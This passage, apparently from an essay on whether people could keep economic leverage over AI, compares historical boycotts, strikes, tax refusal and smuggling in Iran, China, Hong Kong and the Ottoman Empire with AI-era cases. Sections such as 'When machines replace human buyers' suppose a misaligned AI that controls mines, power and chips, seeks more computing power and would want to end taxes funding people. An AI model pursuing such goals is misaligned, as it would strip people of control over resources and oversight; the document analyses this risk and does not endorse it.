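Britain had given up on the monopoly, but it still wanted the company paid. The company asked for £650,000 and Iran offered £300,000. The British government mediated, and they settled on £500,000. Hansard records that J. W. Lowther, the junior foreign minister, told Parliament that the government considered £500,000 a fair demand, and later the same day that it had pressed only for arbitration and not for any particular sum. James Bryce, a Liberal member, did not believe that Iran had raised its offer by £200,000 without pressure.

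The company had spent far less than that in Iran. It said it had put £139,000 into tobacco, buildings, furniture and machinery, which it now had to hand over, and £55,000 into salaries, travel and other running costs. Lowther reached a total close to £500,000 only by adding the £300,000 the company had paid for the concession. Most of the compensation therefore covered the price of a right that the shah had originally given away for a promise of future payments.

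The boycott destroyed a business that might have made large profits, but investors as a group seem to have got back more than they paid in. By Lowther's figures, the company had raised about £433,000 in cash, and the rest of its capital was shares it gave the syndicate.

The British-owned Imperial Bank lent Iran the money, though some accounts name Russia as the lender. In May 1892 Lowther told Parliament that "the Persian Bank" was acting for the Iranian government in the settlement. When a member asked whether Russia was lending the money, he replied that he was not aware of it. The British army's *Military report on Tehran and adjacent Provinces of North-West Persia* (1922), now in the Qatar Digital Library, names the Imperial Bank as the lender and gives the interest rate as 6 percent.

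The confusion is understandable because Russia was involved twice. In April 1892, a Russian loan was proposed to pay the compensation. *Confidential. Persia* (1904), an official British summary, reproduces a telegram in which Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, objected to any deal that gave a foreign government control over the southern customs. In 1900, Russia lent Iran a much larger sum, part of which repaid the British loan. Hansard (1900) records a member of Parliament calling the earlier debt the "Anglo-Persian Loan of 1892".

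After Iranians got rid of the foreign tobacco monopoly, interest on the British loan came to £30,000 a year, twice the minimum rent that the tobacco company would have paid to Iran. It was also the country's first major foreign loan, and Encyclopaedia Iranica's *History of Banking in Iran* notes that it gave the Imperial Bank more leverage over the government. The Russian loan of 1900 gave the lender even more power. If Iran fell behind on its payments, the bank could take control of the customs houses pledged as security, as Lowther's successor explained in Hansard.

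They may still have made a good bargain. If the prospectus was even roughly right, the company's shareholders would have taken more than £370,000 a year from the Iranian tobacco trade for fifty years, so the compensation equalled less than two years of their expected profits. *Sabah* doubted that the company could earn so much, because smuggling would be easy. But even if profits had been only a fifth of the forecast, the monopoly would have cost Iranians far more over its fifty years than the loan did.

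### Boycotts in China and the Ottoman Empire

In 1905 Chinese merchants organized a boycott of American goods to protest the laws that kept Chinese laborers out of the United States. It began in Shanghai in July and spread to other ports, where people refused American cloth, kerosene, flour and cigarettes. President Theodore Roosevelt ordered immigration officials to treat Chinese merchants and students better. But the exclusion laws stayed in place, and the boycott faded after the Chinese government turned against it at the end of August. Congress did not repeal the laws until 1943, when China was an American ally in the Second World War.

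American exporters lost business in 1905, but they sold only a small part of their goods in China. They also had little influence over exclusion, because its strongest supporters were workers and politicians in the American West who had nothing to lose from a boycott in Shanghai. The Chinese boycott put most of its pressure on people who could only write to Congress, whereas the Iranian one had put pressure on the man who could cancel the concession.

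China boycotted Japan many times, and the boycott that followed Japan's invasion of Manchuria in September 1931 was among the most damaging. Japan supplied about a quarter of China's imports in 1930 and about a seventh in 1932. Few boycotts have coincided with such a large fall in trade, though this one was not the only cause. There was also fighting around Shanghai in early 1932, and China then lost control of the Manchurian customs houses. Japan wanted Manchuria more than it wanted Chinese customers and had an army nearby, so it responded with more force. Its navy demanded that Shanghai suppress the anti-Japanese organizations, and its troops attacked the city in January 1932 even though the mayor had accepted the demands.

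The Ottoman boycott of 1908–09 was more successful. After Austria-Hungary annexed the Ottoman province of Bosnia and Herzegovina in October 1908, Ottoman consumers stopped buying Austrian goods, including the fez, the red felt hat that most Ottoman men wore and that Austrian factories largely supplied. Port workers also refused to unload Austrian ships, which made the boycott much harder for shoppers or merchants to evade.

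In February 1909 Austria-Hungary agreed to pay the Ottomans 2.5 million Ottoman liras, but it kept Bosnia. It also accepted a rise in Ottoman import duties from 11 to 15 percent and promised to support ending the capitulations, but neither concession could take effect until the other powers agreed. Britain and Germany were still blocking the duty increase in 1914. The boycott of Austrian hats gave the Ottomans some leverage over Austria-Hungary through its exporters, but it put no pressure on Britain.

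Of these boycotts, only the Iranian one aimed to end foreign control over a country's revenues or trade. The others concerned immigration and territory, though the Ottomans also gained a promise about tariffs. China's long boycott of Hong Kong in 1925–26 depended so heavily on a strike that it is better understood as one. The record therefore contains only one clear success, against a young company that had a single product, no army, and a contract the host government could cancel.

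### Who pays for AI

In 2026, AI companies sell to individuals, businesses and governments. Some individuals pay for monthly subscriptions, but most people who use chatbots pay nothing. Businesses buy subscriptions for their employees or pay for each request their software sends to a model. Investors and lenders have also paid for a large part of the computers and research, in the hope of future profits.

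AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can also buy things, such as computing time or another company's AI service. For now, they spend the money of the people or businesses they work for, who can stop the purchases by closing the account.

A household boycott would directly reduce only one of these sources of income. During the tobacco boycott in Qazvin, anyone could see a lit pipe, but most people today cannot tell whether their bank used AI to check a loan application, or which company's model it used.

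The most prominent user boycott so far, a campaign called QuitGPT, urged people in early 2026 to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It grew quickly when ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, agreed to supply the US military after its rival Anthropic had refused the government's terms. The organizers claimed more than a million participants, counting people who shared the campaign's messages as well as those who cancelled. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time. OpenAI kept the contract but soon added restrictions on domestic surveillance. Critics in the press and among AI researchers were also attacking the deal, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to lost subscribers.

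Many of those who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The boycott was easy to join because nobody had to give up AI, and such a boycott can work well against one company's policy for the same reason. But switching from one system to another would achieve nothing against economic domination by AI systems as a group. Users would have to give up AI altogether, as Iranians gave up tobacco, and persuade their employers to do the same.

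### Why companies replace their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a simple economic model to show why companies' need for customers may not stop them from putting everyone out of work. People often cite that need in reply to fears about automation.

In one model, several identical companies sell to the same market, and each decides what share of its workers to replace with AI. Replacing a worker saves the company money but reduces what that worker can spend. With N companies, each one keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only 1/N of the resulting lost sales.

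Let s be the saving from automating one task and ℓ the spending that the market loses as a result. Automation gets harder as a company moves on to less suitable tasks, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. As long as the results fall between 0 and 1, a company acting alone will automate a share of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N) / k,

while the share that would give all the companies together the highest profit is

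(s − ℓ) / k.

The first is always larger when there is more than one company and laid-off workers spend less than before.

One of the paper's examples shows how large the difference can be. The wage for a task is 1 and having AI do it costs 0.30, so each automated task saves 0.70. Laid-off workers replace 30 percent of their lost wages from other jobs or benefits. They would have spent half of the other 70 percent in this market, so each automated task removes 0.35 of sales. If there are seven companies, the one that automates the task loses only 0.05 of this 0.35. With k set at 1, each company automates 65 percent of its tasks, which adds less than 2 percent of the original wage bill to profits. If they all stopped at 35 percent, automation would add about 6 percent.

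All the companies can foresee this, but foresight doesn't change their incentives. A company that held back would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would also give up its own savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that an agreement among the companies would fail for the same reason. A universal basic income would help people live but would not change what a company gains from the next layoff. Of the policies they examine, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be 0.30 per task, the part of the lost sales that falls on other companies.

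The model covers one industry at one moment and leaves open how many laid-off workers will find new jobs at similar pay. If they all did, the problem would disappear. The paper also acknowledges that layoffs have not yet happened on a scale that would make the effect easy to measure, and it describes the effect as a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

Companies can depend collectively on human customers while each company's layoffs steadily reduce what those customers have to spend. People who have lost their salaries have already cut their spending, so they have less to withhold. A boycott organized after mass layoffs would therefore be weaker than one organized before them.

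### When machines replace human buyers

Demand can come from the companies' owners as well as from human workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider the case where owners spend part of their profits in the same market. In the example above, owners fully replace the lost demand once they spend half of their profits there. If automation removed more spending than it saved in costs, however, owners could not make up the difference even by spending all their profits.

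Although the model does not include machines as buyers, its arithmetic would be the same if the owner were an AI system that spent its profits on chips, electricity and robots. The economy would produce different things, since an AI does not need consumer goods such as shampoo, and companies that sold only to people would shrink or close. But total demand might not fall. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional version of this outcome, in which robots with legal rights earn and spend their own money. They become the main consumers as well as the main producers, and the stock market rises or falls with industries in which robots serve other robots.

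People might keep some financial leverage during the transition, because companies need people's savings as well as their purchases. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help pay for the machines that replace them. Until machines earn enough to finance their own expansion, people could in principle refuse to invest in AI. Such a boycott would be hard to organize, since much of this money is in pension funds that their members do not manage, and rich investors could supply some of what ordinary savers withheld.

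An AI that sold things to other machines would still be using a market for the same reason people do, to get things that others own. If one AI system controlled power stations and another controlled chip factories, the first could sell electricity to the second and use the money to buy chips. Human customers would matter to them only if people also had something to offer in exchange, such as land, minerals, skilled work or permission to build.

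If a single AI system, or several that cooperated, controlled the mines, power stations, factories and transport it needed, it would not have to sell anything. A tobacco company makes cigarettes for money and has no use for those it cannot sell. But an AI whose goal was more computing power could use its electricity and chips directly, so a boycott would leave it with more of both.

The same problem could arise even if people still had plenty of money to spend. If they no longer worked, and lived on a basic income that the government funded by taxing AI systems, every purchase would return some of the tax money to those systems. If people boycotted the systems, the systems would keep the goods they would otherwise have handed over. Their real interest would be in ending the tax. The government's ability to collect the tax would protect people, and their spending would add very little protection.

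People could try to design an economy in which their purchases still gave them leverage. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that a fully automated economy should aim to produce what people choose to buy, with prices guiding the AI systems that run it. A boycott would work almost perfectly in such an economy, because the AI would change what it made when people bought less. But this depends on people having successfully given the AI the goal of producing what they choose to buy, and a misaligned AI that could already supply itself would have no reason to adopt that goal.

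## Strikes

Unlike a boycott, which cuts a company's income, a strike can leave it with nothing to sell. The longest strike in Chinese history began in the British colony of Hong Kong in June 1925 and lasted sixteen months. The strikers and their supporters in the nearby Chinese city of Canton (now Guangzhou) did enormous damage to Hong Kong's trade. They won almost none of their demands, although they helped change British policy toward China.

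### The shootings and the walkout

In May 1925 a worker named Gu Zhenghong died of gunshot wounds after confronting supervisors at a Japanese-owned cotton mill in Shanghai. On May 30 police under British command fired on protesters there. Leong's *From the May Thirtieth Movement to the Canton–Hong Kong Strike* gives the death toll as thirteen, while Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database gives it as nine. Unions in Canton and Hong Kong planned a sympathy strike, and on June 18 and 19 Hong Kong's seamen, tram workers and printers walked out.

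On June 23 troops guarding Shameen, the British and French settlement in Canton, fired on a march and killed 52 people. Canton responded with a boycott of Hong Kong, and within a week 100,000 workers had left the colony. Without the shooting, the walkout might have ended within weeks, since it was over events in another city.

According to the database, 250,000 people had left Hong Kong by the end of July. Leong counts the same number of strikers, about a third of Hong Kong's population and half of its workers. Cao and Seifert (2025), in *The British Labour Movement and the Strikes in Hong Kong 1925/6*, give a lower figure of more than 100,000 workers at the peak. The figures may differ partly because, according to colonial records, many of those who left were not strikers. Some were students, and others probably left because food had become expensive or they were afraid.

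### Canton's food, lodging and money

A striking tram driver who stayed in Hong Kong had rent to pay and no wages, and the government could jail or deport him. If he went to Canton, the strike committee gave him free travel, meals and a bed, perhaps in a former casino or an unused railway coach.

Motz's *Great Britain, Hong Kong, and Canton*, a 1972 thesis based on British government records, lists where the money came from. The committee raised more than 5 million Chinese dollars, or about US$2.5 million. Of this, the Canton government, run by the nationalist Kuomintang party, supplied 2.8 million Chinese dollars, Chinese people overseas gave 1.3 million, and fines and the sale of confiscated goods brought in 600,000. Divided among 100,000 people over sixteen months, the fund comes to about three Chinese dollars each a month, so it could have paid for little beyond food and shelter.

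Hong Kong's governor, Sir Reginald Stubbs, tried to change who ruled Canton. He asked London to let him spend $1 million on "anti-Bolshevik" parties there, and later to let him arm Ch'en Chiung-ming, a general who was fighting the Kuomintang for control of the province. London refused both requests. On October 31 Hong Kong sent Ch'en an airplane anyway, but his army was already collapsing, and the plane returned the next day. Ch'en had tried to suppress the boycott in the territory he held, and if he had won, the strikers could have lost their food, lodging and protection all at once.

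### What the strike cost Hong Kong

By July the port was almost idle, the trams barely ran, and hospitals were close to shutting. Depositors then rushed to withdraw their money from the banks. According to Motz, 52 percent fewer ships entered and left Hong Kong in 1925 than in 1924, although the strike covered only the second half of the year. British shipping to Canton fell by 88 percent in the last five months. Land and share prices collapsed.

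Cao and Seifert report that Hong Kong's trade dropped by half in 1925. Motz's figures for goods shipped on to Chinese ports show smaller falls, of 28 percent for foreign goods and just over 35 percent for Chinese ones.

Estimates of the total loss differ even more. Motz gives about US$1 million a day during the worst periods, while Leong gives 7 million Hong Kong dollars a day, several times as much. The database's total of at least US$300 million in lost trade averages roughly US$600,000 a day, which is closer to Motz's figure. Even at that rate, Hong Kong lost more in a week than the strike fund raised in sixteen months. This comparison understates the cost to the strikers' side, since it leaves out the wages they gave up and the trade Canton lost.

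The British government lent Hong Kong £3 million to cover its deficit and support its economy. So each side relied partly on an ally's money, and the outcome depended on how long the allies would keep paying.

### Replacement workers and pickets

While the strikers were out, volunteers in Hong Kong drove trams, staffed hospitals and guarded the streets, and many strikers who had stayed in the colony took jobs because they needed the money. By December 1925 the strikers were demanding the dismissal of their substitutes as a condition of settlement, so employers had evidently filled many of the vacancies. The colonial government maintained that the strike had ended in August and that only the boycott continued.

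Most strikes would have failed at this point, but these strikers had found other ways to hurt Hong Kong. Although the colony could train new tram drivers, it had no other way to reach the markets around Canton. More than 2,000 strikers joined an armed force of pickets, which patrolled the rivers and wharves, seized British goods and stopped people from returning to the colony. Leong says 120 pickets died on duty. People in Canton feared the pickets too, and one of the city's own leaders admitted that the boycott had never had full public support and that the pickets had forced people to comply.

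Canton found a way to trade without Hong Kong, through which more than 90 percent of its trade normally passed. The boycott at first kept out nearly all foreign shipping, and the city's customs receipts in July 1925 were 69 percent lower than a year before. In the following weeks Canton narrowed the boycott to Britain, allowing ships of other nations to trade there if they carried no British goods and did not stop at Hong Kong. By October receipts were higher than a year earlier, and in January 1926 they were 80 percent higher.

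### Why the strike ended

The strikers had asked for an eight-hour day, a minimum wage, free speech, equal treatment with Europeans and a vote for a Chinese member of the colony's legislature. They later added demands that Hong Kong's governor had no power to grant, such as the end of foreigners' legal privileges in China. The main obstacle in the negotiations, however, was Canton's demand that Hong Kong compensate the strikers for their lost wages, which Hong Kong refused. In July 1926 Britain offered a $10 million loan for a port and a railway link, but on terms that kept the money from the strikers.

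The Kuomintang then stopped its monthly payments to the strikers because it needed the money for the Northern Expedition, a military campaign it launched that month to take the rest of China from regional warlords. The pickets made up the difference by extorting more from Canton's merchants. In late August they fired on a motorboat carrying passengers to the Hong Kong steamers. On September 4 British gunboats seized the pickets' boats and drove the pickets from the wharves. Canton's leaders feared that Britain would attack the city while their army was away.

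Canton called off the strike and boycott on October 10 without a settlement. Clementi (1926), who had succeeded Stubbs as governor of Hong Kong, told London a few days later that the Canton government clearly wanted to be rid of the pickets, if only to increase its revenue. Canton had just announced new taxes on trade, partly to support the about 30,000 strikers still in the city. British officials privately agreed not to object, and accepted that taxes on Hong Kong's trade would now fund the compensation its governor had refused.

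The strikers had depended on Canton more than it depended on them. In Hong Kong, the government outlawed at least fifteen labor organizations and in 1927 banned political strikes. Hong Kong's seamen had done much better in 1922, when they won raises of up to 30 percent after striking for about fifty days. They had asked for something the shipowners could afford, and the ships could not leave without them.

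The larger strike had more effect in London. Motz argues that from early 1926 efforts to end Hong Kong's crisis dominated British policy toward China and turned Britain from hostility to conciliation toward the Kuomintang. Britain gave up its settlements at Hankou and Jiujiang in 1927 and its leased port of Weihaiwei in 1930, around the time China regained control of its tariff. But Chinese crowds had already occupied the two settlements, and the Kuomintang's army was conquering much of the country. Britain would have had to come to terms with the Kuomintang eventually, so the strike probably hastened the change rather than caused it.

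### The workers AI production still needs

A trained AI model keeps running if its developers go on strike, because other people can operate the computers it runs on. The workers who could stop it soonest are those who supply the electricity and keep the data centers going. But data centers usually have backup generators, and unless strikers at a power station could cut power only to data centers, they would also cut off homes and hospitals. Many governments restrict strikes in essential services for this reason, as Hong Kong did in 1927.

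Chip workers have power because advanced AI chips depend on so few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's supply, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. But chips already in data centers can run for years, so a strike at TSMC would mainly limit how fast AI companies could expand.

The plants are also highly automated. In July 2024 several thousand employees of Samsung Electronics, a major maker of memory chips, held the first strike in the company's history. Samsung said production continued normally, and the strikers lost their pay and returned without a deal in less than a month. Workers at its rival SK Hynix did much better in 2025 without striking. Their company was the leading supplier of the memory used in Nvidia's AI processors and could sell everything it made. After the union threatened a strike, SK Hynix agreed to put 10 percent of its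 operating profit into bonuses. The agreement made its employees much richer but gave them no say over how anyone used AI.

Construction workers, particularly electricians, are scarce wherever companies are building data centers and chip plants. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Local unions objected that the company was passing over Americans. TSMC reached an agreement with them that December, promising more local hiring and training, but it had shown that it could bring in substitutes from abroad.

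Data labelers, who write, sort and grade the examples that train AI models, are usually much easier to replace. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya. In 2025 a contractor that supplied people to grade Google's AI answers laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of the workers believed their grades were training an automated system to take over the job. Doctors, lawyers and programmers who do this work are harder to replace, but their work also makes the model less dependent on their help.

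AI researchers and engineers won the clearest recent victory, against OpenAI's board, whose formal duty was to put the public interest ahead of profit. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI could not have replaced them, and they could afford to go because Microsoft had offered them all jobs.

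Smaller protests have had less effect. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. AI researchers are unusual among scarce workers because automating their jobs is one of their employers' main goals.

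### Strikes over AI

The best-known strikes over AI took place in Hollywood in 2023. Screenwriters stopped work for 148 days and actors for 118. The writers won a rule barring studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or making writers use AI. The actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio made a digital copy of them. Pay was also a central issue in both strikes.

Video game performers struck over similar questions from July 2024 to June 2025. They also won rules on consent for digital copies, including the right to suspend their consent during a future strike. Without that right, a company could use a performer's digital copy to break the performer's own strike.

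These contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so they don't cover someone who makes a film at home with an AI video generator. When OpenAI released a new version of its generator, Sora, in 2025, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. OpenAI tightened its rules after he and the actors' union complained. The union could not have called a strike, because it had no contract with OpenAI and no members working there.

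The fastest success came in October 2024, when dockworkers shut ports on the American East and Gulf coasts over pay and automation. Within three days employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, and the final contract kept limits on fully automated equipment. Like the Hong Kong seamen in 1922, the dockworkers could hold up ships from the first day. They also had to win before employers could install machines to do their work.

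### Why a job may not give its holder leverage

The economist Noah Smith argued in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that people could stay employed even if AI became better than them at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it is best to specialize in the work where your lead is greatest, or your disadvantage smallest. AI needs computing power, and as long as that is limited, using it for one task means giving up another.

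Suppose an hour of computing can produce either $500 worth of chip design or $100 worth of tutoring, and an hour of a person's time can produce $50 worth of tutoring. The AI is twice as good a tutor, but moving it from design to tutoring would lose $500 to gain $100. It makes more sense to leave the AI designing chips and hire the person to teach.

The tutor's wage depends on computing staying expensive. Half an hour of computing does as much tutoring as an hour of the person's time, so nobody will pay the tutor more than half the hourly price of computing. When computing costs $500 an hour, this limit is $250, so the tutor can earn up to the full $50. If the price falls to $10 an hour, the limit falls to $5. Smith accepts that his conclusion depends on such limits. He also warns that AI could bid up the price of energy and other resources until people could not live on their wages, and suggests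 that governments might have to reserve some for human use.

Even if Smith is right about employment, a strike by the tutor would achieve very little. When computing costs $10 an hour, a customer can replace the tutor with half an hour of computing at no loss. When it costs $500 an hour, some families lose their lessons, but the AI keeps designing chips. The servants who joined the Hong Kong strike were in a similar position. British families disliked losing them, but the port stopped because the seamen and dockers left.

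Everyone in an economy could have a job while human work added only 2 percent to what AI systems produced for themselves. In Mohseni's bargaining model, people who could only withhold that work could bargain for at most 2 percent of resources. Comparative advantage explains why both parties gain from trade, but one may gain almost nothing.

### Collective bargaining over data

People supply AI companies with information as well as labor. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain together over that information. Information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. If a single newspaper asks an AI company for payment, the company can use a rival's report of the same event instead, which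 makes the newspaper as replaceable as the competing suppliers in Mohseni's model. A coalition of most newspapers would be much harder to replace.

Such organizations would negotiate over what companies could use the data for, what companies had to report and how they paid contributors. Vincent and colleagues want researchers to improve methods for estimating how much particular data affects a model, because sellers need some idea of what their data is worth. They argue that AI companies would gain too, because people provide better information when they share in the benefits. They fear that without collective bargaining, a few companies or even a single one could end up controlling information and capital, an outcome they call a "capital singularity".

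Unlike striking workers, most people who withheld their data would lose no income, because they aren't paid for it. Newspapers that depend on AI search tools to send them readers are an exception. But nobody can take back information that companies have already copied, so a data strike would affect only what people produced from then on. It would matter most for things like fresh news, unpublished measurements and records of how experts work.

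AI companies also have substitutes for the work that strikers withhold. They can train a model on another model's output, or have it practice on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Some people outside the coalition would also sell their work cheaply.

Governments would have to help, because independent sellers who agree on prices may be breaking competition law. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to allow such agreements, although they doubt that ordinary regulation can succeed against the political influence of AI companies. Their own plan could face the same opposition.

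The largest payment for training data so far has come from a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated copies of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the authors' leverage came from copyright law and the way the company had acquired the books, rather than from withholding anything.

### A labor-led ban on advanced AI

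Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, want to use labor's power to stop advanced AI altogether. They respond to a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warnings that would build support for a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a serious accident may never come in time, and that it is hard to justify letting people come to harm to frighten others. They would rely instead on anger over lost jobs. If AI put people out of work quickly in many countries, they argue, unions could lead an international campaign for a ban, perhaps with support from small businesses also at risk.

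The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappeared slowly, people might find other work, accept small concessions or blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people worried about AI might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income. They concede that this is ethically dubious, but consider it less so than exploiting accidents, because society generally allows companies to replace workers with machines. They also recognize that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or push skilled people toward misusing AI.

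The plan is also weak in practice because mass layoffs would undermine a strike even more than a boycott. People who have lost their jobs can still vote and protest, but they have no work to withhold. A union that publicly opposed unemployment benefits while its members were losing their jobs would probably not keep them for long. The paper suggests that one group could speed up automation while another organized the workers, but it acknowledges that the strategy might be self-defeating if the public found out.

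A ban might also come too late, because AI could become dangerous before companies had used it to replace many people. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that widespread automation should come first, because investors will want to see profitable products before they fund more powerful systems. This is plausible while AI companies depend on outside money, but investors have already invested huge sums on the promise of future profits.

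They expect unions to cooperate across borders once the threat is serious enough. The British response to the Chinese strikes of 1925 is not encouraging. Cao and Seifert describe considerable sympathy in Britain for the strikers, and a campaign there called Hands off China eventually had about 80 local committees. But British unions were preoccupied with a dispute in the coal industry at home and took more interest in China only after their general strike had failed in 1926. When British communists later tried to disrupt military preparations against China, the seamen's union opposed them.

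A ban would require even closer cooperation, because AI companies and their investors could move to any country that refused to join. Unions whose members are still hard to replace, such as those in chip plants, power and construction, could start pressing for a ban before mass layoffs. They would have to persuade those members to give up wages for a cause that would benefit everyone, while some of them were earning very good wages from the AI boom.

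## Tax refusal and smuggling

A foreign lender may not need workers or customers in the country that owes it money, but it does need people there to pay taxes. If the government has pledged a particular tax to repaying the debt, evading that tax takes money more or less directly from the lender. Refusing to pay any other tax hurts the lender only if the government becomes too poor or weak to keep its promises.

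Lenders preferred taxes that were hard to refuse. Customs officers could hold a merchant's cargo at the port until he paid, whereas a land-tax collector had to go from village to village and might meet a crowd at any of them. Refusal therefore tended to hurt the government first. Suppose a government collects 10 million liras a year, including 3 million in customs duties pledged to foreign banks. If the public withholds half of the other taxes, the government's own income falls from 7 million to 3.5 million, and the banks still get their 3 million.

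### The Sichuan railway protest

In 1905 the western Chinese province of Sichuan set up a company to build a railway to Hankou, now part of Wuhan, so that the profits would stay in the province. The company sold shares, but it got most of its money from a 3 percent levy on harvests, and landowners who paid it received share certificates. By 1911 the company had raised about 12 million taels of silver (a tael weighed a little over an ounce) and laid about ten miles of track.

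In May 1911 the imperial government took over the provincial railway companies. Less than two weeks later it signed a loan agreement with British, French, German and American banks to finance the lines. It offered Sichuan's shareholders only partial compensation, in bonds rather than silver, and on worse terms than it gave other provinces. Many people who paid the government's land taxes were among these shareholders because of the harvest levy.

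In August more than 10,000 people rallied in Chengdu, the provincial capital, and merchants closed their shops. On September 1 the company's shareholders called on the whole province to stop paying the grain tax. This threatened the government that had signed the agreement but did not affect the banks' security, which was duties on trade and salt. Six days later the governor-general, Zhao Erfeng, arrested the leaders. When a crowd came to demand their release, his soldiers opened fire and killed 32 people in the city.

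The tax refusal had lasted less than a week by then, so it can hardly have cost the government much money. It mattered mainly because it provoked the arrests. After the shooting, secret societies and revolutionaries raised armed bands that may have totaled more than 100,000 people. The government dismissed Zhao and offered the shareholders full compensation, but the fighting went on. It sent troops from neighboring Hubei province to Sichuan, which weakened the garrison at Wuhan, and revolutionaries there rose on October 10. The transfer helped the rising less than it might seem, because some of the soldiers who left had sympathized with the revolutionaries. The emperor abdicated four months later.

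The revolution ended the dynasty, but the new republic accepted the old government's foreign debts. By 1913 foreign officials had custody of the customs duties and joint control of the salt tax. Sichuan's landowners had helped destroy the government that stood between them and the foreign banks, and the banks' representatives gained more direct control over tax revenue.

### The Najaf ruling against taxes

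In June 1908 Mohammad Ali Shah of Iran closed the new parliament by having troops under Russian officers shell it. Several senior clerics in Najaf, in Ottoman Iraq, supported the constitution. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, one of them, Mohammad Kazem Khorasani, ruled that Iranians should remove the shah and not pay taxes to his government. Like the cleric behind the tobacco boycott, Khorasani lived where the shah could not arrest him.

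But refusing a tax is much harder than giving up tobacco, because a peasant who obeyed this ruling had to face the governor's men, whereas a smoker could obey the earlier one by putting down his pipe. Governors commonly bought their posts and then collected enough to recover the price, so a governor whose district stopped paying could be ruined. Reportedly, only about a tenth of what officials took from the people reached the treasury. Most of the loss from a tax refusal would therefore have fallen on the collectors rather than the shah, so the collectors had a strong reason to use force.

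The shah was still vulnerable because he had few other sources of money. Customs revenue was the strongest part of the state's finances. It rose from £200,000 in 1898 to £600,000 in early 1904 after Belgian officials reorganized the customs, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *CONSTITUTIONAL REVOLUTION ii. Events*. But the government had already pledged most of this revenue to Russian and British lenders. Inflation had cut the value of the land tax, and even before the coup the government had been spending about £600,000 a year more than it received. If Iranians stopped paying the land tax, the shah would have to borrow.

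The constitutionalists also tried to stop the shah from borrowing abroad. Russia wanted to join Britain in lending him £400,000, but Britain insisted on guarantees that he would not spend it on suppressing the constitution. In January 1909, when news spread that Russia was considering a loan of £200,000, constitutionalists protested to foreign diplomats and the European press. Under the constitution, the state could not borrow without parliament's approval, and no parliament was sitting, so a lender risked the next government refusing to repay. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Russia that giving the shah money would be "worse than futile".

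A ruler who cannot pay his soldiers may let them loot instead. A Turkish newspaper reported a speech in which the Russian commander of the shah's Cossack Brigade promised his men all the wealth of Tabriz, the city that led the resistance, if they captured it. The speech may not be authentic, but other witnesses also thought that the hope of loot was holding the besieging army together.

It is hard to tell how many Iranians withheld taxes because of Khorasani's ruling. By March 1909 the shah's opponents held Tabriz, Rasht, Isfahan and Lar, and his tax collectors could not have raised much there even without the ruling. In July armed constitutionalists took Tehran and deposed him. The shortage of money probably made his war harder to fight, but it did not reduce Iran's foreign debt, which customs revenue continued to service.

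### Smuggling under the Ottoman tobacco monopoly

Unlike the taxpayers of Sichuan, Ottoman tobacco smugglers took money from revenue that the state had assigned to its foreign creditors. In 1883 the Ottoman Public Debt Administration handed its tobacco monopoly to a new company, the Régie, owned by the Imperial Ottoman Bank and two banking groups from Vienna and Berlin. Birdal explains that the Régie owed the Administration 750,000 liras a year whether or not it made a profit. This protected the bondholders from smugglers, because the Régie's shareholders would bear the first losses. Birdal suspects that the Administration was also glad to leave the policing to someone else, since it was bound to be unpopular.

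The Régie controlled tobacco from the field to the shop. A farmer needed its permission to grow any, and could not plant a plot smaller than about 460 square meters or one hidden behind a stone wall. Its agents registered the crop before and after the harvest and charged the farmer for whatever was missing. Within a year it had cut the number of tobacco factories from at least 300 to 12, all its own. The number of growers fell from about 227,000 in 1882–83 to about 101,000 five years later.

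Those who remained complained that the company understated the quality and weight of their tobacco. Smugglers paid them two or three times the company's price and still undercut it in the shops. In 1890 the Régie sold 6 million kilograms in the empire, while smugglers sold an estimated 12 to 13 million, about two-thirds of the total.

Smuggling did not require the discipline of a boycott, because neither growers nor smokers had to make a sacrifice for the common good. Growers earned more and smokers paid less, though both ran a risk. When a preacher in the Black Sea town of Giresun told people to give up tobacco, they went on smoking. The thesis *Tobacco smuggling in the Black-Sea region of the Ottoman Empire 1883-1914* argues that the company's treatment of farmers forced many of them into smuggling. Oruç's *İşkodra’da Reji Şirketi ve Tütün Kaçakçılığı, 1885-1910* describes a similar surge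 in smuggling around Shkodër, in Ottoman Albania, where growers and merchants fiercely opposed the monopoly.

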